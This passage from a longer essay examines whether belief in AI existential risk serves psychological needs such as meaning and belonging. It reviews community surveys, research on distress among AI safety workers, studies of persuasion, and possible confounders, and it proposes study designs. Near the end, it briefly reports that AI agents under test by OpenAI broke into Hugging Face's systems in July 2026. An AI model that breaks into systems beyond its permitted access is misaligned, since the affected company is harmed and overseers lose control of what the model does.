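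People who need order should also prefer a definite answer, but the people who think most about AI risk often don't have one. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, the middle half of the answers to the question about a global catastrophe ranged from 30% to 80%. If respondents were giving the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, their risk estimates would range from 20% to 70%, which is just as wide. The question covered every kind of catastrophe, so the answers don't measure how certain respondents were about AI, but the group doesn't seem to have replaced confusion with a clear story.

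*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 psychiatric review, suggests that uncertainty about whether humans can keep control of AI may cause lasting, poorly defined fears, and that a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce these fears. If so, people who most need the world to be predictable may suffer most from taking AI risk seriously.

Therapists told Rodriguez that some people who work on these problems enter a state of permanent low-level emergency and compulsively check the news. Rodriguez guesses that watching a danger approach feels safer than being surprised by it. Greenberg compares this to a friend who is afraid of flying and flies only after checking that the weather is perfect. After each safe flight, the friend learns that flying is safe if he checks the weather, so his fear never goes away. A person who checks for AI news every hour may be trying to regain control, but the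 belief created the anxiety they are trying to relieve.

Working on the problem seems to help more. Greenberg's team surveyed people in fields such as existential risk and animal welfare, and some reported that their anxiety fell once they started doing something, even something small. In her summary of the episode, Rodriguez (2026) writes that agency was "more bearable than passive dread". Acting on a problem is ordinary control, whereas compensatory control is the comfort of believing that events follow an order. This evidence supports the idea that acting on a frightening belief is better than just having it, but it doesn't show that the belief comforts people.

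### Friends, meetups and the Secular Solstice

The 2023 LessWrong survey has the most detailed figures on community life. Only 17.8% of those who answered had attended a Secular Solstice, the rationalist community's most church-like event. It is a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches, which the community created as a counterpart to religious holidays.

Most respondents also had little contact with each other in person. About 60% had never attended a LessWrong meetup, 26% had gone once or a few times, and 14% went regularly. Outside meetups, 73% did not see other members in person as part of everyday life. The median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site. The typical reader may be even less involved, being less likely to take the survey.

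A minority are much more attached. When the organiser asked respondents for the most important community in their lives, 40 wrote family, 33 rationality, 22 friends (without specifying which ones), 16 effective altruism, 5 AI safety and 5 church. Rationality, effective altruism and AI safety together received 54 mentions, more than family did. The organiser counted every group that a person listed, so those mentions came from at most 54 people. That is less than a tenth of the survey's 558 respondents, though many apparently skipped the question.

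AI safety was mentioned no more often than church. The organiser was surprised that it came up, since he thought of it as a field of work and not as a community. The field has presumably grown since then. But someone whose closest friends are rationalists may have met them through fan fiction or an interest in probability, and may think the danger from AI is small.

Only 11% of the 2023 respondents had found LessWrong through a friend, while 28.5% came from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and 16% from a link on Scott Alexander's blog. This is weak evidence against the belonging explanation. If loneliness drew people in, many of them should have arrived through other people, but lonely people may also spend more time reading online and have fewer friends to recommend the site.

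Effective altruists seem to value the social side of the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* cites 2021 interviews with about 20 organisers of local groups, who named friends and community among the main reasons people continue to get value from the movement. Other reasons included career benefits, wanting to have an impact and learning interesting things. But organisers are probably more sociable than most members, and they were explaining why people stay, not why people first became convinced of the movement's ideas.

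Benefits that people find after joining the community do not explain why they came to believe. About 16% of the LessWrong respondents had been in a relationship with somebody they met through the community, but they probably did not adopt a belief about superintelligence to find a partner, especially in a community with so few women. Friendship may still keep some people in the community and make it harder for them to admit that they have changed their minds about AI.

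As with the search for meaning, researchers would have to measure loneliness before people encounter the arguments. A correlation between p(doom) and attending meetups would not show that loneliness leads people to the belief, because meetups might persuade people that AI is dangerous, or people who already think so might attend them to talk about it.

The belief can also make people lonelier. Rodriguez mentions friends and relatives who don't understand why anyone would worry so much about AI. In Greenberg's survey, 32% of respondents reported loneliness or isolation, according to *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter on the post, who had recently returned home from campaigning, writes that people who think about AI safety find very little support or understanding from those around them unless they are in the San Francisco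 Bay Area or perhaps Washington. People in that position would probably have a better social life if they gave up the belief.

### Existential anxiety about AI

If belief in AI doom met these needs well, it should make believers feel better. Much of what they report suggests it makes them feel worse, though the study that seems most relevant is one of the weakest.

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. They reported very high levels of existential anxiety, which is distress about matters such as death, meaninglessness and guilt, and warned of a "psychiatric pandemic". In their survey, 96% feared death, 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness and 87.7% felt guilt over potential AI catastrophes.

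The researchers recruited a convenience sample through social media, and half of the participants were aged 20 to 30. They took a general questionnaire with 13 yes-or-no items, none of them about AI, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each one. One item was "I often feel anxious because of feelings of guilt", and somebody who felt guilty about neglecting their parents could easily have said yes to it. None of the items is about a catastrophe or about whether AI will cause human extinction, so the study did not measure belief in AI doom.

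The study also had no comparison group that answered the same items without the words about AI. The closest substitute was the 143 participants who said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. They averaged 8.62 out of 13 for existential anxiety, while those who had used ChatGPT averaged 8.65. If news about AI were causing the anxiety, the unaware participants should have scored lower.

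The headline percentages also look inflated. About 90% said they often thought about death and felt anxious, and about 62% rejected the statement that they were not anxious because they were prepared for death. The 96% seems to count everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of these items.

Some of the answers are hard to believe. In one of the most religious countries in the world, only 17.7% agreed with "I know life has meaning". The phrase about AI, or reading the items in English, may have confused people. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because the answers to the 13 items imply an average score of about 9.6, while the group averages imply about 8.8.

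People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work averaged 9.35 for existential anxiety, compared with 5.85 for the 26 people who strongly disagreed. This may only mean that anxious people worry about both their jobs and existential matters.

### The toll on people who work on AI risk

*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* also describes Greenberg's survey of about 80 people who were much more concerned about AI risk, mostly aged 25 to 45. The median respondent reported six kinds of psychological difficulty. Trouble switching off from work was the most common (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Hopelessness or depression affected 29%, and fear of death 22%. Nearly half (45%) had considered cutting back or leaving, although few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

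In the post, a writer whom commenters call Julian describes his anxiety about AI risk as "biting my nails, whitening my knuckles". He finds it especially stressful to watch the world press ahead with the technology he is trying to make safe. Ivanov, a psychotherapist, writes in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that his clients in the field have distinctive problems well beyond "doomerism". These accounts don't sound like descriptions of a comforting faith. But they probably overrepresent distress, because therapists see people who need therapy and anxious people have more reason to write about anxiety.

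Greenberg's respondents chose to take part in a survey about psychological challenges, and some of them worked on factory farming instead of AI. It is also unclear how much of their distress comes from the subject and how much from the job. A commenter on Julian's post used a language model to gather comparable figures on young academics. In one survey, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work, and in another, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts. Greenberg's survey had about 80 respondents, so its 45% figure for thoughts of leaving has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points and does not show a difference from the young academics.

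The commenter suggests that people in AI safety may prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering. A more ordinary explanation is long hours, competition for status and a series of short contracts. Another commenter replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar levels of distress in the two fields would suggest that the subject itself adds to it. The first commenter then gave evidence that many AI safety jobs are also temporary. The ordinary causes seem to explain much of the distress, though probably not the fear of death.

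Effective altruists as a whole report a happier experience. In the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey, 36.8% said their involvement had improved their mental health, 16.4% said it had worsened it and 36.0% said it had made no difference. The Centre for Effective Altruism points out that people who left because of bad experiences are probably missing from these figures, which would make the movement look better for people than it is. For example, if 40 of every 100 people who join feel better, 30 feel the same and 30 feel worse, and half of those who feel worse leave before the survey, then 47% of the remaining 85 feel better and only 18% feel worse.

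In a rough comparison from the same survey, longtermists, who prioritize the far future and often risks from AI, did not differ significantly from people who focus on present problems such as poverty. If fear of AI doom made people miserable, or a mission to prevent it made them happy, some difference should have appeared, unless the two effects cancelled out. More engaged members were more likely to report an improvement but also more likely to report a decline, so deeper involvement in the movement may help some people more and harm others more.

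Two earlier surveys of effective altruists add little evidence. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports that 45% of 303 respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder, but a survey on mental health attracts people with mental health problems. Greater involvement in the movement had no significant link with mental health in any of 20 regressions. The *2021 EA mental health survey results* come from 352 people, and the organisers designed that survey to learn about members who struggle, not to count them.

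### When a distressing belief gives life a purpose

Defenders of the psychological explanation can reasonably reply that people can be anxious and exhausted and still feel that their lives matter, as parents of small children often do. A commenter on Julian's post argues that believing the stakes are enormous makes people both work hard and worry. If so, evidence of distress does not refute the claim that the belief provides meaning. It does count against Billet's suggestion that such beliefs help people cope, if coping means feeling calmer.

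To test the reply, researchers would have to measure anxiety, loneliness and the presence of meaning separately rather than as a single wellbeing score. They would also have to separate the effects of the belief from those of working on AI safety. Some people who think AI will probably kill everyone have unrelated jobs, such as accounting, and some AI safety researchers put the risk at 1%. If the belief itself provides meaning, accountants who hold it should have more meaning than other accountants. If the meaning comes from the work and colleagues, safety researchers should have it even if they aren't worried, and accountants who hold the belief should have no more than other accountants.

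Training programmes offer a practical way to run part of this test. According to a commenter on Julian's post, MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has since accepted only 4 to 7%. Many of the people it rejects presumably take the risk as seriously as those it admits. Researchers could survey all the applicants before the decision and again a year later, then compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If the successful applicants found more meaning and became less lonely while the others did not, the benefit would come from the work and the companionship, since both groups started with similar beliefs. The disappointment of rejection would exaggerate the gap at first, so a third survey a few years later would help.

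## What the correlations can and cannot show

Even if a survey did find that atheists, lonely people, or people who fear death were more likely to believe in AI doom, an unmet need would be only one possible explanation. They might also have heard more of the arguments, started with different assumptions about how the world changes, or been prone to worry in general. There is direct evidence for some of these alternatives.

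### Hearing the arguments

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counter-arguments for another 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. The surveys asked about AI existential risk itself, which is rare in this field. People estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

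Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 percentage points, and none lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

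An hour of argument may be enough to change what people believe, but the study had no control group, its co-author Soares gave the talk, and some people may have felt they should sound convinced. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk didn't impress them, the true rise was smaller. The audience was also unusual. It put the risk at 50.5% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

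One result even counts against the idea that arguments explain the belief. People who had read a lot about AI risk should have arrived at the talk with higher estimates than newcomers, but they didn't. Perhaps newcomers who choose to attend a talk on AI extinction risk are already worried, or perhaps the arguments have a strong effect at first that fades as people hear the replies.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about religion or meaning in life, so a defender of the need claim can say that the arguments persuaded the people who needed them. Two more questions on the first form would have tested this. If people searching for meaning had moved by 12 points and everyone else by 2, the need would matter even though an argument caused the change.

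Among AI experts, too, familiarity with the arguments is weakly correlated with concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of those emailed. It asked how well they knew ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals are. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better they knew it, the less they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (r = −0.23).

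Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. But about 9% of the experts were AI safety researchers, who presumably learnt the terms because they were already worried. They scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower than the academics on the statement that the risks are overstated. Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else. They alone would then produce a correlation of

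0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.23,

which is the whole of the observed link, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

Field also ran an experiment in which the experts each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose a little afterwards, but no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two texts of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The finding doesn't contradict the Harvard result, since the experts at Harvard hardly changed their views either.

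Working on AI does not seem to be enough to make people worry about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

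The 3% doesn't measure how many people believe in AI doom, or even how many take it seriously, because worry is a poor guide to belief in extinction. Still, if technical knowledge alone produced the belief, existential risk should have come up more often. The belief seems to depend on contact with a particular set of arguments, or with the people who make them.

### Different pictures of the world

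Some people know the arguments well and are still not persuaded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a spring 2023 project with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learnt to summarise the other's arguments well.

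The two groups barely converged. The concerned group's median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics.

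The two groups agreed about more than you might expect from these numbers. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

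According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Even the sceptics thought there was a 30% chance of eventual disaster, so it is hard to see this as a disagreement between people who have faith and people who don't.

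But these were only 22 people, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed. A difference in worldview, such as how much someone trusts a long chain of reasoning, may itself have a psychological cause. The Forecasting Research Institute allows that causes unrelated to evidence may have played a part. It noticed that the sceptics were more likely to finish tasks on time, which may mean they were more conscientious, and some reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait.

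*Why They Disagree* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion from arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about morals. This finding is useful for understanding the debate but provides little evidence about motives, since podcast guests give their own reasons and are unlikely to mention a need they are hiding or don't know they have.

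### Worriers and people who distrust authority

Neuroticism, a tendency to become anxious or upset easily, is an obvious possible confounder. An anxious person might fear death, feel lonely and fear AI without any of these causing the others. The data conflict, and none are about belief in AI doom.

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano's study of 402 Americans, found that more neurotic and lonelier people viewed AI's effects less favourably, while people with better social skills and higher self-esteem were more positive about AI. Lonely people may take a dim view of many things, so the loneliness result need not mean that fear of AI meets a need to belong, though a critic could read it that way. The study may mostly show that contented people are more cheerful about the future.

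*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found no clear link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI among 298 Americans (r = −0.07), though a sample of that size would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.16. The link with distrust was stronger, with people who suspected that secret organisations and hidden plots shape events having more negative attitudes to AI (β = −0.22, p < 0.001), even after controlling for age, gender and eight other personality traits. Agreeable people, who tend to trust others, were more positive (β = 0.27).

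Someone who distrusts companies and governments has no reason to believe them when they promise to keep AI safe, so distrust can lead fairly directly to fear of AI without involving a need for meaning. Conspiracy theories may also meet psychological needs, which could support the substitution account, but all 11 factors together explained only 14% of the variation in attitudes, so neither account explains much.

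Some people expect humanity to end soon, whatever the cause. In a YouGov poll, 30% of Americans under 30 thought humanity's end was at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were more concerned about AI as a threat to humanity, but the age gap was about as big for asteroids, alien invasions and acts of God. The gap on AI is therefore weak evidence that growing up with computers makes people afraid of them.

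Studies of religion and AI doom could avoid mistaking a general pattern for one specific to AI by including a question about asteroids. If nonreligious people were more likely than religious people to expect extinction from both AI and asteroids, the explanation would have to cover extinction in general. Similarly, general unease could explain much of the worry about superintelligence in Clearer Thinking's survey.

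### A correlation with no effect behind it

A confounder can produce a convincing correlation between being nonreligious and believing in AI doom, even if neither affects the other. In an invented example, 10,000 adults answer a survey, and 1,000 of them work in computing. People in computing are more often nonreligious, and they are more likely to have met the arguments about AI. Of those in computing, 20% believe in AI doom, compared with 4% of everyone else. Within each group, religious and nonreligious people are equally likely to believe. Across the whole survey, however, nonreligious people are more likely to believe, because a larger share of them work in computing.

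| | Nonreligious people | Of whom believers | Religious people | Of whom believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in computing | 600 | 120 | 400 | 80 |
| Do other work | 2,250 | 90 | 6,750 | 270 |
| Everyone | 2,850 | 210 (7.4%) | 7,150 | 350 (4.9%) |

Overall, 7.4% of nonreligious people and 4.9% of religious people believe in AI doom. The nonreligious are about 1.5 times as likely to hold the belief, and with this many people the p-value is about one in a million. But religion has no effect on anyone in this example, and the difference disappears when the analyst compares religious and nonreligious people separately among programmers and among everyone else. A newspaper that saw only the overall figures could wrongly report that atheists are replacing religion with belief in AI doom.

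In a real survey, it would be harder to remove the difference completely. A survey that used occupation to measure exposure to the arguments would miss an accountant who reads LessWrong every evening, and it would count a programmer who has never heard of AI risk as exposed. If a survey measures exposure badly, part of the false link with religion will remain after the correction.

Controlling for occupation could also remove a real effect. Suppose some people lose their faith, feel the lack of it, and go into computing because they want to help build or restrain a superintelligence. Occupation is then a mediator, and holding it constant hides the process the researchers are looking for. The numbers in the table would look the same if occupation were a confounder instead. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know whether each person lost their faith before or after choosing their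 job.

### An effect with the wrong correlation

Substitution may be real even though religious people are more likely to believe in AI doom, because religion could make that belief less likely in one way and more likely in another.

Suppose that religion meets people's need for meaning, so that each extra unit of religiosity directly lowers AI doom belief by 0.10 units. This is the effect that substitution predicts. But suppose that religion also makes people uneasy about humans creating minds. Each unit of religiosity raises that unease by 0.5 units (a), and each unit of unease raises AI doom belief by 0.3 units (b). The effect through unease is a × b, and the two effects add up:

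total effect = direct effect + (a × b) = −0.10 + (0.5 × 0.3) = +0.05.

A survey that measured only religiosity and belief in AI existential risk would find slightly stronger belief among more religious people. If the units are standard deviations, the correlation is 0.05, and a survey of 1,000 people would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The researchers would probably report no link, and critics of the substitution hypothesis would say it had failed.

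A positive correlation in the general surveys therefore doesn't rule out substitution. But defenders of the hypothesis have to say which other influence is hiding the effect, and they have to say so before they see the data. With enough freedom to choose that influence afterward, anyone could reconcile any hypothesis with any result.

They could then measure unease and hold it constant, which should bring back the −0.10. But holding unease constant can also make the data look like substitution where there is none. Suppose two people are equally uneasy about AI, one devout and one not. The devout person's unease may come from religion. The other person's must come from something else, perhaps an anxious temperament, which may also lead to AI doom belief. Among equally uneasy people, the less religious would then believe more because they are more anxious. To avoid this error, the survey has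 to measure temperament as well.

### What comes first

Most surveys in this field measured everything at once, so they cannot show whether people lost their religion or began searching for meaning before or after they came to believe in AI existential risk. For example, a churchgoing teenager might spend two years arguing with atheists on LessWrong, become convinced about AI risk in the first year, and stop going to church in the second. A survey taken ten years later would count this person as a formerly religious person who worries about AI, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, even though the worry came first.

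Researchers can partly deal with this by asking the same people the same questions several times. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* did this for a related problem, following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Repeated surveys like this can test whether loneliness predicts later changes in chatbot use, and whether chatbot use predicts later changes in loneliness.

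The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Both could be true, since lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier. If loneliness and belief in AI doom reinforced each other in the same way, a study that measured loneliness with one question could easily detect the effect in only one direction.

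Even if loneliness precedes belief in AI existential risk, it may not cause it. A divorce might make someone lonely in March and leave them with long evenings to read about AI by June. Loneliness would then predict the belief, although the free time caused it.

### Who is in the sample

Almost nobody in the communities that worry most about AI is religious, which is another problem for studies of those communities. Suppose the correlation between religiosity and p(doom) is −0.20 in the general population, and religiosity varies only half as much on a forum. The correlation on the forum will be only about −0.10, even if religion has the same effect on everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 780 people instead of 190.

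The way people come to join a group can distort survey results more. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are religious, and that 10% of each half believe in AI doom. All the believers join a forum, and so do half of the other nonreligious people, who like its arguments against religion. The forum now has 50 religious members, all of whom believe in AI doom, and 275 nonreligious members, of whom 50 (18%) do. A survey of the forum would suggest that religion makes people believe in AI doom, even though the two are unrelated among the original 1,000 people.

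LessWrong's few religious users are an imperfect test of whether belief in AI risk replaces religion. A Christian who stays on a mostly atheist forum may have an unusually strong reason to be there, and worry about AI is a likely one. Even if Christians there gave the same p(doom) as atheists, the belief could still be replacing religion for people outside the forum.

National surveys avoid this kind of selection, but they miss the people the critics are writing about. If 10,000 American adults have organised their lives around AI risk (an invented figure), that is about one adult in 26,000, and a poll of 2,000 will most likely include none of them. Researchers would have to recruit them through employers, training programmes and conferences, and compare them with people of the same age and education who are just as devoted to something else, such as preventing nuclear war. Without that comparison,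 researchers might mistake traits that devoted people share for traits specific to people devoted to AI risk.

### A motive doesn't settle the question

None of these studies could show whether AI is dangerous, because people can have a motive for believing something that is also true. Estimating how likely AI is to cause human extinction requires looking at AI systems and the arguments about them.

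People who have a motive for holding a belief can still change their minds in response to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI model, using evidence tailored to the person's own conspiracy theory, lowered belief substantially and durably. Psychologists have often said that such theories are nearly impossible to correct because believers need them. If belief in AI doom did meet a need, people might still give it up when they heard a good enough reason.

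The same questions apply to people who dismiss the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) borrows the language of science denial and looks for the "causes" of scepticism and the culture that supports it, much as critics of the doomers do with belief in the risk. It calls the sceptics very smart and ethical people who are making a great mistake. AI researchers have careers to protect, and Kestin and Soares suggest that choosing this career could bias researchers towards low estimates of the risk. That may be true, but Soares leads an institute that warns about AI, so a sceptic could say something similar about him.

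*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* tried to measure a bias among 543 people that it calls "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. It also examined how this bias relates to people's sense of control over their lives. But the measure overlapped strongly with single questions about how positive or negative people felt about AI, so it may measure little more than whether people like AI. Calling the optimism excessive also assumes an answer to how dangerous AI is. A scale of "AI doom proneness" would have the same two problems.

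### Studies that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to test substitution would be to follow religious and never-religious people for several years. Researchers would ask them every year about religion, the search for meaning, loneliness, contact with arguments about AI, and the probability of extinction from AI and from an asteroid. If substitution is right, people who leave their religion should start searching for meaning, and their AI estimate should then rise more than that of equally well-informed people who stayed religious or never were. Their asteroid estimate should change little. If both estimates rise, the leavers may have stopped believing that God would prevent extinction.

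Such a study needs to be large, because few people leave their religion in any one year. In a panel of 10,000 with 7,000 religious members, if 3% of those members left in a year, there would be 210 leavers. If 5% of the people who stayed believed in AI doom, the study could reliably detect a difference only if about 10% of the leavers did. Adding a few questions to an existing panel would be cheaper than starting a new one. The New Zealand survey that Jackson and colleagues used, for example, has already recorded its members' religion and occupation.

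Experiments could test the effects of psychological need and argument together. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either Routledge and colleagues' essay on meaninglessness or a neutral one. They would then randomly assign each person to read either an argument that AI poses an existential risk or another text of the same length, and ask for their p(doom).

| | If the argument alone persuades people | If a need for meaning helps it persuade them |
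|---|---|---|
| Neutral essay, then the argument | p(doom) rises | p(doom) rises a little |
| Meaninglessness essay, then the argument | p(doom) rises by the same amount | p(doom) rises more, especially among the nonreligious |
| Meaninglessness essay, no argument | No change | Perhaps a small rise |

If the meaninglessness essay added 0.2 standard deviations to the argument's effect, the experiment would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the essay added more among nonreligious people would take several times as many. Samples this large are far bigger than those in the classic experiments, but they are common in online surveys. A null result would not rule out an influence from needs that build up over years.

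Public talks offer a way to study the separate question of whether the belief then satisfies a need. If a talk like the one at Harvard had more applicants than seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and survey the winners and losers before the talk, a week later and six months later. The losers would be the missing control group. If the winners' p(doom) and sense of meaning in life both rose while the losers' stayed the same, the talk would have caused both changes. The added meaning might still come from being with other people or having something to do, rather than from the belief, so the organisers should also ask what people did afterwards.

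People who stop believing in AI doom could be just as informative, but nobody seems to have studied them. If they started looking for meaning elsewhere, that would suggest the belief had met a need, whereas relief would suggest it had been a burden. Only six people at Harvard lowered their estimates, so researchers would have to search for several years in communities where the belief is common.

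An event that reaches everyone at once can take the place of an experiment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute had found in 2023 that sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their forecasts if AI demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. If people respond to evidence, estimates of the risk should have risen most among those who had doubted that AI would behave like this. If psychological needs drive the belief, the rise should be concentrated among people who were already searching for meaning, whatever they had thought about AI before.

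A survey can show who changed their minds only if it questions the same people before and after the incidents. A poll with new respondents each time can show only that the average moved. As of early October, no published survey seems to have asked the same people the same question about AI extinction in both the spring and autumn of 2026. The Harvard audience gave its estimates in March, but anonymously, so nobody can question those people again. A panel that asked such a question that spring could still question its members again, but it would also need a record of who was religious and who was looking for meaning at the time.
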